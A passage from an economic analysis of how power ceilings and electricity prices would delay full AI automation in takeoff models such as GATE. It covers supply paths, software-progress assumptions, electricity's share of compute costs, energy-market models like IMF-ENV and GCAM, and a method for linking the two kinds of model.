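Power grows on all three supply paths, and growth on the lower path helps it catch up, so the lower path's growth rate is added to the denominator. Here k is the ratio of power on the higher path to power on the lower path at the date when the higher path reaches the milestone. At the end of 2030, the high path provides 326 gigawatts and the low path 100, so k is 3.3. With a software rate of 0.70, the low path supports the same effective compute one year later than the high path, and the middle path about half a year later.

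Under GATE's threshold, full automation comes after 2030, and the paths have moved further apart by then. The next table estimates the date by adding up usable computation year by year, starting from 1.2e30 FLOP a year at the end of 2026. It assumes that half of this computation goes to training and that the power growth rates continue after 2030. The first row has no power limit and assumes that chip sales keep growing at their recent rate, with computing capacity rising 2.5-fold a year.

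The software columns all start from an efficiency of 1 at the beginning of 2025. In the first, efficiency grows at a constant 70% a year. The other two use GATE's software equation, with research spending of either $1 trillion a year or the initial $5 billion. The dates are in decimal years (2035.5 is mid-2035) and come from arithmetic on GATE's equations, not from a run of the model.

| Power supply | Software grows 70% a year | GATE's equation, $1 trillion a year | GATE's equation, $5 billion a year |
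|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2033.2 | 2033.2 | 2034.4 |
| High path | 2033.8 | 2034.0 | 2035.3 |
| Middle path | 2034.7 | 2035.2 | 2036.8 |
| Low path | 2035.5 | 2036.4 | 2038.5 |

In the central column, the ceiling delays full automation by about nine months on the high path, two years on the middle path and just over three years on the low path. The delays are longer when software progresses slowly, as the rule predicts. They would also be longer if developers used less of their computation for training. Reducing the share from half to a tenth would postpone full automation on the middle path by about two more years.

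Some of these paths become hard to believe after 2030. Without a power limit, AI would need about 2,000 gigawatts in 2033, far more than the generating capacity of the United States. Even the high path reaches about 1,200 gigawatts by the end of that year. If power on the middle path stayed at 167 gigawatts from 2030 on, full automation would move from 2035.2 to 2036.6. The delay is only 1.4 years because chips and software keep improving.

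A power ceiling matters much less if GATE's adjustment costs stay in place, because they already slow hardware growth to roughly what the power supply can support. Under the central software assumption, the simplified case from the previous section reaches full automation in 2036.5 with no power limit, starting from 1e29 FLOP a year and with improving chips. The high and middle power paths would never bind, and the low path would delay full automation by less than two months.

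This doesn't show that electricity is plentiful, because the same cost formula predicts only about a quarter of the hardware the world added in 2025. An analyst should adjust the formula to match recent chip deliveries before adding the ceiling. Otherwise, a delay that power supply would cause may appear in the model as a delay caused by chip factories.

### When research needs computation

The delay rule assumes that software improves equally fast under both ceilings. This is true in GATE as long as research budgets stay the same, because software progress in the model depends on research spending, not computation. The developers modelled it this way to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately.

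Ryan Greenblatt notes in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that the model doesn't appear to cover computation spent on research experiments. Greenblatt thinks experiments currently use more computation than either training or useful inference.

Other models link progress to computation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes an approach in which progress depends on computation for experiments and automated researchers, and on the share of research tasks that AI can do. The post attributes this approach to both Davidson's model and GATE, but in GATE's published equations, progress depends only on dollars spent.

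Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the dependence to its extreme. In their main model, experimental computation is the only input to algorithmic progress:

growth of software efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The equation describes the steady rate that the model reaches after a transition of some months.

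Under this assumption, the delay rule takes a simpler form. A run with k times less power has the same history of physical computation as the other run, only later. Since software depends entirely on that history, it is late by the same amount. The delay is the time that chips need to make up the missing power:

delay = ln(k) / g_efficiency

Lowering the power ceiling tenfold then delays full automation by 6.8 years instead of 2.2. Faster algorithmic progress no longer shortens the delay, because the power shortage slows that progress too.

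Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which human researchers contribute. They use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental computation a weight of 0.33. They set λ/β at 0.95 and have staff growing 1.6-fold a year. With these values, the delay rule gives a delay of about four years for a ceiling ten times lower.

If software depended entirely on experiments, the delays on the supply paths would be about one and a half times as long as in the central column. The low path would reach full automation almost five years later than the case without a power limit, and the middle path nearly three years later.

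The evidence doesn't show which assumption is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computation at AI companies. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but their elasticity of substitution is close to zero in its alternative model, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive.

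They also cite evidence that algorithms improve faster at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, is 1.5-fold a year for small systems and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A power ceiling that kept developers at smaller scales might therefore slow their measured software progress, even if they had as many researchers and ideas as before. At 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold lower ceiling causes a delay of 3.1 years, compared with 1.8 years at 2.5-fold.

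AI systems that do research add another demand for power. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. If digital workers replace human researchers, a power ceiling limits both the number of digital researchers and the experiments they can run.

### Software progress under a fixed ceiling

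AI might instead improve software so quickly that a power shortage hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this with computation held fixed, as it would be under a constant power ceiling with no improvement in chips. Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in software efficiency increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Better algorithms affect this rate directly, by making the next discoveries easier or harder, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI researchers.

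In the paper's rough calibration, software progress can accelerate on its own if one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many AI benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the gain has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. That was still too small in September 2026, but the paper reports that the effect has been getting stronger and may cross the threshold soon.

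Even then, software would need room for further improvement. If it improved a trillionfold, the middle of the range that Forethought considers possible, the training run for full automation would take 1e22 physical operations. H100-class chips could perform them with about 3,900 kilowatt-hours of electricity, less than half of what an average American household uses in a year. If software can improve that much, a power ceiling affects how soon developers find the algorithms but hardly restricts the final training run.

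The ceiling could still slow the search considerably. GATE's calibration starts from an estimate that research progress rises with the 0.4 power of labour. If AI did all the research and a tenfold lower ceiling meant a tenth as many AI researchers, software would improve at about 40% of the speed (10^(−0.4)). An advance that took two years under the higher ceiling would take five. The delay would be longer if the AI researchers also ran short of computation for experiments.

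*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers but leaves out limits on computation for training and experiments. It leaves a full account of how developers divide computation among these uses to future research. Without that account, an analyst can only give a range for the delay to full automation. For a tenfold lower power ceiling, a reasonable estimate is 2.2 years if money drives algorithmic progress and 6.8 years if experiments do.

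### What the planner would change

If the planner responded to the ceiling by moving money from chips to software research, software progress would speed up only modestly. In GATE, raising software spending from $1 trillion to $20 trillion a year speeds up progress by about 50%, because spending has an exponent of only 0.14. The faster progress would shorten the delay while software was still far from its maximum.

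The planner could also get more computation from the same power by retiring old chips earlier. Suppose total power is constant, 30% of chips are replaced each year regardless of age, and the energy efficiency of new chips improves by 40% a year. The fleet then performs 60% of the operations it could if every chip were the newest model. Replacing all the chips at once would raise computation by two thirds, equal to about half a year of growth at the fastest rates in the delay table. GATE's planner would have no reason to retire chips early unless the analyst also added energy efficiency to the model.

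The division between training and inference has a larger effect. Devoting more of the available computation to training brings full automation forward but leaves less to run digital workers in the meantime. Reaching the threshold with the smallest possible training run also means that the hardest tasks take an extremely large amount of computation to perform. A digital worker on the hardest task then needs 1e29 effective FLOP a year, which requires 44 megawatts with a software efficiency of 100 and H100-class chips.

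Each tenfold increase in the training run cuts the inference requirement per digital worker a hundredfold, until a run 316 times the minimum size brings the power per worker down to about 440 watts. A planner with little power might therefore keep training well after AI could perform every task. Epoch AI's documentation reports that training falls to zero after full automation, but in the equation for inference requirements, further training still lowers the requirement until the run reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP. An analyst who adds a ceiling should report both the date of full automation and the number of digital workers the remaining power can support.

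### Published runs with a limit on computation

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of GATE or Davidson's model with a binding power ceiling. *GATE* suggests that users could cap large training runs to imitate regulation, but reports no results for such a cap. The cap would also differ from a power shortage because it would leave inference unrestricted.

Some related work includes a limit on computation or energy but doesn't simulate how it would delay automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy in which total computation approaches a fixed maximum. People can keep some jobs in that case, because automating them is possible but takes too much of the limited computation. The result is a mathematical argument and gives no dates. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates energy demand from AI running into a supply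 limit, but it takes the growth of demand as given, so a shortage can't affect automation.

The closest published exercise is a forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. It uses the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and computation at OpenAI grew at nearly the same rate.

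They replace that growth in computation with OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, and then hold growth at its rate for 2029–2030. Operations per dollar keep improving as before. Computation follows roughly the old trend until about 2028 and then slows, which delays the milestones as follows:

- AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

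More demanding milestones have longer delays because a larger part of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

To test the link between computation and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. A single straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. They don't consider two families decisive evidence, and they found some signs of diminishing returns. When they account for diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

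The slowdown in their forecast comes from spending, not electricity, and affects one company. Their model also rules out self-sustaining software progress, so its delays are likely to be too long if AI research becomes less dependent on computation. But their online tool accepts any path of computation, including one calculated from a power ceiling.

In the main model, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of computation. If OpenAI's computation grew at the same rate as the world total, the time horizon would double every 11 months on the high supply path, every 14 on the middle path and every 17 on the low path.

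## Raising the price of electricity

Unlike a power ceiling, a higher price doesn't fix how much electricity AI can use. As the price rises, electricity moves from buyers who earn little from each kilowatt-hour to those who earn a lot. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect this to happen in the United States. They think data centres will need more power than the grid can generate and transmit, but that suppliers will still meet the demand. They expect suppliers to charge a premium if they can deliver power at the most constrained hours and places, or quickly and without the grid.

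A shortage can also limit how much power AI uses and raise its price at the same time. If AI companies compete for a fixed 100 gigawatts, they bid up the price until demand falls to that amount. The price determines which companies get the power, but AI as a whole still runs on 100 gigawatts. In a model that already includes this limit, the higher price isn't a further loss to the economy, because it only moves money from the owners of chips to the owners of power.

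### Electricity's share of the cost of compute

An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts on average, or 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt American data centre uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average industrial price in 2024, weighted towards the states where companies are building data centres. At this price, this electricity costs about $1,020 a year.

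To compare that with the hardware, Epoch AI converts a chip's purchase price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor of 0.24. This factor is the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to cover the purchase and a normal return on the money. A $40,000 chip then costs $9,600 a year, and electricity makes up 10% of the total. A $30,000 chip costs $7,200 a year, and electricity makes up 12%.

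These shares are too high, because the total leaves out the cost of servers, networking, buildings, taxes and staff. Epoch AI's model includes them and arrives at $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. It assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its rated power and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. The electricity bill per megawatt follows from those figures:

1,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590,000 a year

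Electricity makes up 7% of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt facility, but the share depends on how long the hardware lasts. If it lasts three years, the facility costs about $13 billion a year and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If it lasts seven years, the annual cost is $7 billion and the share rises to 8.4%.

Other evidence also suggests the share is low. The consultancy CRA (2025) estimates the capital cost of a large data centre at about $12 million per megawatt, and concludes that energy and generating capacity may be a relatively small factor in its economics. HEC Paris describes a study in which electricity for 113 gigawatts of planned American data centres costs about $85 billion a year in 2035. That is about $750 million a year per gigawatt, close to the $730 million that a gigawatt used continuously costs at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

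Estimates based on company accounts fall on both sides of 7%. *Power Hungry*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), multiplies companies' reported electricity use by average American prices. Electricity came to 13–15% of total costs at specialised data-centre companies such as Equinix, but only about 1.5% at AI platform companies in 2023, up from 0.8% in 2019. Neither figure is electricity's share of the cost of compute. The data-centre companies' accounts leave out the servers that many customers bring themselves, which are the most expensive item, and the platform companies' costs include their other business activities.

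The next table shows how much a higher electricity price would add to the cost of compute. The first two shares come from Epoch AI's model, the first using a hardware life of three years and the second using the model's standard assumption. The third share counts only the cost of electricity and a $30,000 chip.

| Electricity price | Share of 4.5% | Share of 7% | Share of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | +5% | +7% | +12% |
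| Ten times as high | +41% | +63% | +112% |

With the central share of 7%, doubling the price of electricity offsets about three months of progress in price-performance at GATE's initial rate, and a tenfold rise offsets 21 months. Both figures assume that energy efficiency improves as fast as price-performance.

By the same numbers, AI companies can bid high for electricity to run chips they already own. The cost of those chips is sunk, so an operator keeps them running as long as revenue exceeds the electricity bill. If a data centre earns just enough to cover its $8.5 million per megawatt, and staff and maintenance are ignored, it can pay up to about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, 14 times the price in Epoch AI's model. An operator deciding whether to buy new chips would stop at a much lower price, because the revenue also has to pay for the chips.

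Data centres could bid for much more electricity, because most of it now goes to other users. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 4% of America's. However, they used 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2024, so a national price may not reflect a local shortage.

### The price channel in GATE

The price of electricity enters GATE only through H^max, the maximum hardware price-performance. The default of 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar assumes electricity at $0.01 per kilowatt-hour. At $0.10, roughly today's price, the maximum falls to 1e22. At $1.00, it falls to 1e21, the lowest value GATE allows.

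H^max affects the simulation through Λ, the factor that slows hardware progress near the maximum. The default maximum is five factors of ten above the starting value. After a hundredfold improvement, three of the five remain, so Λ is 0.6. Lowering the maximum to 1e22 reduces the range to four factors of ten, so two remain after the same improvement and Λ is 0.5.

The table also shows how long each improvement would take if spending on hardware research stayed at GATE's initial $100 billion a year. These times come from solving GATE's hardware equation alone, without running the full model.

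| Improvement in price-performance | Λ at $0.01 | Λ at $0.10 | Years at $0.01 | Years at $0.10 | Years at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.80 | 0.75 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| 100 times | 0.60 | 0.50 | 26 | 28 | 34 |
| 1,000 times | 0.40 | 0.25 | 53 | 65 | Never |
| 10,000 times | 0.20 | 0 | 107 | Never | Never |

When electricity costs ten times as much, the first tenfold improvement takes only four months longer, but the first thousandfold improvement takes 12 years longer. Raising research spending to $1 trillion a year shortens the time to reach each improvement by 28%, but the delay from costlier electricity is still much longer for the larger improvement.

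The higher electricity price still makes only a small difference by the time of full automation, which came between 2033 and 2039 in the estimates with and without a power ceiling. After ten years, it leaves price-performance about 6% lower. If developers spent the same amount and bought all their hardware at that lower price-performance, they would have at most 6% less effective compute. Even if effective compute was growing by only 50% a year, the delay would be less than two months.

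The small early effect and large late one make some economic sense, because electricity's share of the cost of compute can grow. Of each dollar spent on compute today, about 7 cents goes to electricity and 93 cents to everything else. Suppose the other costs fall a hundredfold per operation while energy use per operation falls only tenfold. The same computation would then need 0.7 cents of electricity and 0.93 cents of everything else, so electricity's share would be 43%. Doubling the electricity price would then raise the cost of compute by 43% instead of 7%.

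But in GATE, expensive electricity makes research on better chips less productive, when in reality it raises the cost of using a chip. H^max is also a single number for the whole simulation, so a user can't represent a price that jumps in 2027 and falls back in 2032. And since Λ always starts at 1, no value of H^max can make computation more expensive in the first year.

### Adding today's running cost

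To include the electricity bill from the first year, an analyst has to add an item to the planner's budget:

yearly electricity cost = price per kWh × compute stock / FLOP per kWh

With H100-class chips and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $730 million a year for each gigawatt of average draw. The planner subtracts this cost from output before dividing the rest between consumption and investment. The analyst also has to specify how energy efficiency changes over time and average it over old and new chips, as in the conversion to electricity demand.

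The online version of GATE doesn't let users add budget items, but they can approximate the effect of one by lowering initial price-performance, H(0). Over an average life of 3.3 years, a chip uses about $3,400 of electricity, or 8.5% of a $40,000 purchase price. Including that cost means dividing H(0) by 1.085, which lowers it from 1e18 to 9.2e17 FLOP per year per dollar. If electricity costs ten times as much, the lifetime bill is $34,000 and H(0) falls to 5.4e17. Both values are well inside the permitted range.

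This shortcut treats the buyer as paying for a chip's lifetime electricity in advance, so a later price rise can't affect chips already installed. Lowering H from 9.2e17 to 5.4e17 would also speed up hardware progress by about 4%, because progress in the research equation is faster when H is lower. To offset this, the user would need to lower the constant θ by the same percentage.

In the simplified case where a planner spends $20 trillion a year on hardware, a tenfold rise in the price of electricity barely changes how much hardware the planner installs. After four years, with the best-supported starting stock and improving chips, AI draws 80 gigawatts on average. Its electricity costs $58 billion a year at today's price and $580 billion at ten times that. If the planner took the extra $520 billion out of the hardware budget, hardware spending would fall by 2.6%. New hardware rises only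 with about the fourth root of spending, so the planner would install less than 1% less of it.

That result follows from GATE's adjustment costs, which make a chip cost the planner many times its market price and are too steep for recent conditions. The opposite assumption is that developers have a fixed budget and can buy any amount of compute at a constant price. A tenfold electricity price would then leave them with 39% less computation. With price-performance and software improving at GATE's initial rates, they would make up the loss in

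ln(1.63) / (0.275 + 0.70) ≈ 0.5 years

Doubling the price of electricity would delay full automation by less than a month, while cutting the power available to AI to a tenth delays it by 2.2 years with the same rate of software progress. So whether a model represents energy as a price or as a limit on power matters more than the exact size of the price rise.

### An electricity market with AI's growth taken as given

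None of these calculations explains why electricity would become more expensive, but energy economists have models in which its price depends on demand and the cost of supply. The IMF study by Bogmans and colleagues uses IMF-ENV, a computable general equilibrium model, which is a system of equations in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. IMF-ENV covers 25 regions and 36 sectors up to 2030, and distinguishes eight ways of generating electricity, including coal, gas, nuclear, solar and wind.

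Bogmans and colleagues take the growth of AI from forecasts by McKinsey and JP Morgan rather than calculating it themselves. In these forecasts, the power demand of data centres grows by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. They then raise the productivity of the information technology (IT) sector until its electricity use matches the forecasts. For the United States, they also assume that electricity rises from 1% of the sector's costs in 2017 to 4% in 2030.

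The study compares three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** no AI boom, with energy policies as they stood in 2024.
- **AI under current energy policies:** the boom occurs, and the mix of power sources stays as in the baseline.
- **AI under alternative energy policies:** governments also pay feed-in tariffs, which are guaranteed payments to wind and solar producers.

Bogmans and colleagues repeat both AI scenarios with two obstacles to new supply. The first holds the growth of wind and solar power to its average over the previous five years. The second holds investment in transmission and distribution to its baseline level, so the grid still expands, but no faster than it would have without the boom. The next table gives the results for 2030 under current policies, relative to the baseline.

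| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply, without obstacles | +8% (525 TWh) | +3% (145 TWh) | +2% (237 TWh) |
| Electricity price, without obstacles | +0.9% | +0.45% | +0.35% |
| Electricity price, with both obstacles | +8.6% | +3.6% | +5.3% |

The working paper's introduction gives the 0.9% figure for a case with subsidies for renewables. Its results section gives it for current policies, as does *Market Developments and the Impact of AI on Energy Demand* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), the shorter version in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. With feed-in tariffs, the price rises by less.

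The grid was the more important obstacle. In IMF-ENV, every new power station needs additional transmission and distribution, so without extra investment in the grid, the IT sector takes electricity from other users, especially energy-intensive manufacturers. Data centres get their power in every scenario, and the rest of the economy adjusts. Data centres can outbid other users in this way when a model includes an electricity price, but not when it puts a ceiling on AI's power.

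Even the largest of these price rises would barely affect AI developers' costs. Electricity makes up 7% of the cost of compute, so an 8.6% increase in its price makes compute 0.6% more expensive. Bogmans and colleagues also cite a forecast by the consultancy ICF that American wholesale electricity prices will rise 19% between 2025 and 2028, with data centres only one of the causes. A rise of that size would add 1.3% to the cost of compute.

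Electricity could still hold back a takeoff. The American forecast in the study reaches 606 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 69 gigawatts for all data centres. Without a power limit, the fastest path considered earlier needs about 2,000 gigawatts in 2033. A price response estimated for 69 gigawatts provides little evidence about the response at 2,000, because the cheapest sites, turbines and grid connections are used first.

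IMF-ENV also leaves out connection queues, so a data centre that would wait three years for a connection in reality only pays a little more in the model. This makes power easier to get than it is in the current market. But the model also makes it harder to get by requiring all new power to come through the grid, which excludes the on-site gas turbines that developers have used to avoid queues.

Economists disagree about whether data centres make electricity more expensive. In IMF-ENV, each additional unit costs more to generate than the last, which raises the price. Fortune (2026) reports on an EPRI study in which additional demand can lower the average price, because much of what customers pay covers fixed costs, such as power lines, and a utility that sells more electricity can spread those costs over more kilowatt-hours. Fortune adds that this effect may not last. It depends on spare capacity,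 and utilities that have to build new lines and power stations for data centres have new fixed costs to recover.

National averages also hide large local differences. A study from HEC Paris finds a modest effect on national electricity prices, but the 113 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity is concentrated in only 136 American counties, about 4% of the total, and 20 of them account for 60% of it. A takeoff model has no geography, so an analyst who gives it a national price assumes that developers can build where power is cheap.

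Because Bogmans and colleagues derive AI's productivity from its electricity use, their estimate of economic growth depends on the power forecast. The boom adds 0.5 percentage points a year to world output growth between 2025 and 2030. The study's online annex, the IMF's *Power Hungry* (2025), attributes about 65% of the gain to the IT sector's own expansion and 35% to the rest of the economy. A higher forecast for data-centre power would require a larger productivity increase and so produce more growth. The model can't show what happens when better software makes AI more productive without using more electricity.

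### AI computing in GCAM

Kim and colleagues let demand for AI respond to prices in their version of GCAM, which they ran for the United States up to 2050. Two elasticities determine the demand for AI computation. The price elasticity is the percentage change in demand when the price of AI computation rises by 1%, and its central value is −0.7. The income elasticity is the percentage change when income rises by 1%, with a central value of 2.5.

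In the baseline, energy use per operation stays constant, and AI uses about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of all American electricity. Kim and colleagues compare this with two scenarios in which efficiency improves. Computation per joule rises by 34% a year until 2035 in the Rapid scenario, and by 180% per decade, or about 11% a year, in the Slow scenario. The Slow scenario lowers electricity demand somewhat, while the Rapid scenario lowers it so much that they call the result implausible and use it only as a stress test.

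Yet actual chips have improved faster than in the Rapid scenario, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI. The implausible part is the slow growth in demand for computation. If efficiency stays constant, doubling electricity use between 2030 and 2050 only doubles AI computation, which is growth of 3.5% a year, whereas the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a single year. Because GCAM ties AI to ordinary growth in incomes, its projections would not resemble a takeoff under any assumption about efficiency.

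The absolute amounts of computation are also far too low. At the baseline's energy use per operation, 830 terawatt-hours support about 4e28 FLOP in 2050. The world's AI chips already had a peak capacity more than ten times that in January 2026. The electricity totals are reasonable for 2030 because Kim and colleagues adjusted the energy coefficient to match electricity statistics. An analyst who connects GCAM to another model should therefore exchange data in terawatt-hours, not FLOP.

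Kim and colleagues then varied the elasticities. Changing the price elasticity from −0.7 to −0.2 or −1.2 moved electricity demand by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased demand by about 150% by mid-century. They conclude that price-based policies alone would have limited influence on AI's electricity use. They say the response to price is weak because AI hardware has a high fixed cost and runs continuously.

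If demand follows a constant elasticity, a shift of 0.5 in that elasticity changes demand by 5% only when the price of computation has moved by about 10%. So the scenarios behind the finding about prices contain no large price change, and they don't show how AI would respond to one. Applying the same elasticities to the 7% and 63% increases in the cost of compute calculated above gives a better idea of that response.

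| Electricity price | Demand at elasticity −0.2 | At −0.7 | At −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | −1% | −5% | −8% |
| Ten times as high | −9% | −29% | −44% |

If the price of electricity doubles, the response is weak whichever elasticity is right, but the response to a tenfold rise depends heavily on the elasticity. Kim and colleagues took their range of elasticities from research on internet services and Bitcoin, among other things, and nobody has observed how buyers of AI labour react to such a large increase.

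Demand's strong response to income matters more for a takeoff. If incomes double, an income elasticity of 2.5 multiplies demand for AI computation by 5.7, and an elasticity of 3.5 multiplies it by 11. With growth of 30% a year, which *GATE* describes as possible, incomes rise tenfold in about nine years, and an elasticity of 2.5 would then raise demand more than 300-fold. Kim and colleagues did not estimate any of their elasticities from an economy growing that fast, so this calculation shows only how sensitive their model is to the growth rate, which it takes as an input.

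### What each model holds fixed

Takeoff models and energy models each take as given what the other calculates.

| Model | Taken from outside | Calculated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | One long-run electricity price, with no limit on supply | Compute, automation, output |
| IMF-ENV | Data-centre power demand, output in the baseline | Electricity price, power sources, effects on other industries |
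| GCAM with AI computing | Income growth, energy efficiency, elasticities | AI computation, electricity demand and price, emissions |

In their review of earlier work, Bogmans and colleagues regard GATE as theoretical and describe their own approach as more empirically grounded, because they calibrate it to historical data and IMF projections. This calibration is an advantage for the years to 2030, but a model calibrated to ordinary growth can't produce a takeoff, however well it represents power stations. GATE has the opposite weakness, because it models automation in detail but keeps the price of electricity constant even if AI uses more power than every other industry combined.

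### Linking an energy model to a takeoff model

An analyst can connect the two kinds of model without merging their equations by passing results back and forth between them until they agree. GATE's structure suits this approach, since its developers write that the part that turns investment into compute "can easily be embedded in models that take different stances" on automation and the wider economy. The procedure has five steps.

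1. Run the takeoff model with today's electricity price and take the physical compute stock for each year.
2. Convert the stock to gigawatts and terawatt-hours, and divide it among the energy model's regions.
3. Enter this demand in the energy model in place of its own forecast for AI. Replace its income growth with the takeoff model's as well, because a richer economy also uses more electricity for everything else.
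4. Take the resulting electricity price for each year and enter it in the takeoff model as a running cost. Use the long-run price to set H^max.
5. Repeat until neither the price nor the compute path changes by more than a small amount, such as 1%.

The following example uses a simple equation in place of each model. AI companies spend $850 billion a year, which pays for 100 gigawatts of computing equipment at Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt that AI uses raises the electricity price by 2% of today's level. The 2% figure is invented, and it makes the price rise far more steeply than anything in the IMF study so that the adjustment is visible.

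| Round | Price entered, relative to today | AI power | Price returned, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100.0 GW | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 87.8 GW | 2.76 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 89.1 GW | 2.78 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 89.0 GW | 2.78 |

The models converge after four rounds, at 89 gigawatts and an electricity price 2.8 times today's. This takes few rounds because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, so an error in the price causes only a small error in the amount of power. Each round reduces the remaining error about ninefold.

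If electricity supply can hardly expand, the exchange of prices and demand between the models may not converge. A slightly high estimate of AI's demand then produces a very high price, which makes the takeoff model cut its demand too far. The price collapses, and demand overshoots again in the next round. The usual remedy is to give the takeoff model the average of the old and new prices in each round instead of the new price alone.

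The models also have to exchange results for all years at once, because GATE's planner looks ahead, and a price rise in 2032 can change what it buys in 2028. IMF-ENV solves one period after another and ends in 2030, before most of the estimated dates for full automation. GCAM runs past 2030, but normally in five-year steps. A compute stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows almost a hundredfold in one such step, so the analyst would have to shorten the steps or interpolate.

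The analyst could also count AI's benefits twice. Bogmans and colleagues represent AI as a rise in the IT sector's productivity, which increases output, and GATE already calculates an increase in output from automation. After entering GATE's electricity demand directly, the analyst should switch off the productivity increase in IMF-ENV. In GCAM, the analyst should remove the income elasticity for AI for the same reason.

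Sometimes the takeoff model also needs a limit on AI's power supply rather than a price alone. CRA points out that utilities earn a return of only around 10% and have far less incentive than AI companies to build quickly. In years when supply can't respond at all, the energy model can balance the market only by raising the price until some buyers leave. If other users can still cut back, the analyst should pass that price to the takeoff model. If they can't, or if regulators protect their supply, the analyst should cap AI's power use in the takeoff model at the number of gigawatts left for it.

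## Working out output growth when power is limited

Output after full automation depends on how many digital workers the available power can run and how much capital they have to work with, so the date of full automation doesn't determine it. GATE's production function combines digital workers and capital, so an analyst can use it to trace how a power shortage affects output.

### GATE's growth projections and their reception

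With default settings and no power limit, GATE projects very fast growth long before full automation. Potlogea and Ho report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can perform 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires AI to be able to perform closer to 50–70%. The default projection for 2027 is 23%. With all three dampening options switched on, growth is still 12% when AI can perform 40% of tasks, which matches the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. These shares count every task that AI is able to perform, even if people still do it.

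The production function explains why growth accelerates so early. If digital workers are so plentiful that the tasks they perform no longer limit output, all human workers move to the remaining tasks. With capital held fixed, output is then proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65), where f is the share of tasks that AI performs. The table compares this output with its level at GATE's starting share of 10%.

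| Share of tasks AI performs | Output relative to the start, capital fixed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 6.1 |
| 90% | 38 |

Increasing the share of tasks that AI performs from 20% to 30% raises output by a quarter. If that share rises by another ten percentage points each year, output grows by more than 20% a year, even without new factories or buildings.

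Few people treat GATE's early figures as a forecast. Its developer, Epoch AI, doesn't either, and describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions. In a 2025 podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell assumed that AI could take over at most a quarter of work without new physical equipment, so for growth to be that high, even an AI that arrived immediately would have to automate all of that work within two years. When he entered the most pessimistic settings that the model's online version allows, he still got 10% growth in 2030.

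Other economists expect much less from AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares GATE with estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, the OECD and others, the lowest of which imply only modest productivity gains. Some economists quoted in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* argue that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build, which limits how fast GDP can grow.

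Golub is more favourable to GATE but warns that many of its qualitative predictions may be fragile if the elasticity of substitution between tasks changes over time or differs across the economy. The effect of a power shortage also depends on that elasticity, but not on when AI automates a given share of tasks, which is the least certain part of the growth projection. An estimate of the percentage of output lost to a shortage at a given level of automation is therefore more reliable than a projected growth rate for a particular year.

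### How much power a digital worker needs

In GATE, replacing one human worker takes between 1e15 effective FLOP a year for the easiest task and 1e24 for the hardest. With H100-class chips and 2025 software, one watt supports about 2.25e19 FLOP a year, including the facility's overhead. A digital worker therefore needs about 44 millionths of a watt for the easiest task and about 44 kilowatts for the hardest.

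Because the requirement rises exponentially with difficulty, the hardest few tasks dominate the total. If the same number of digital workers performs each task, the average requirement is

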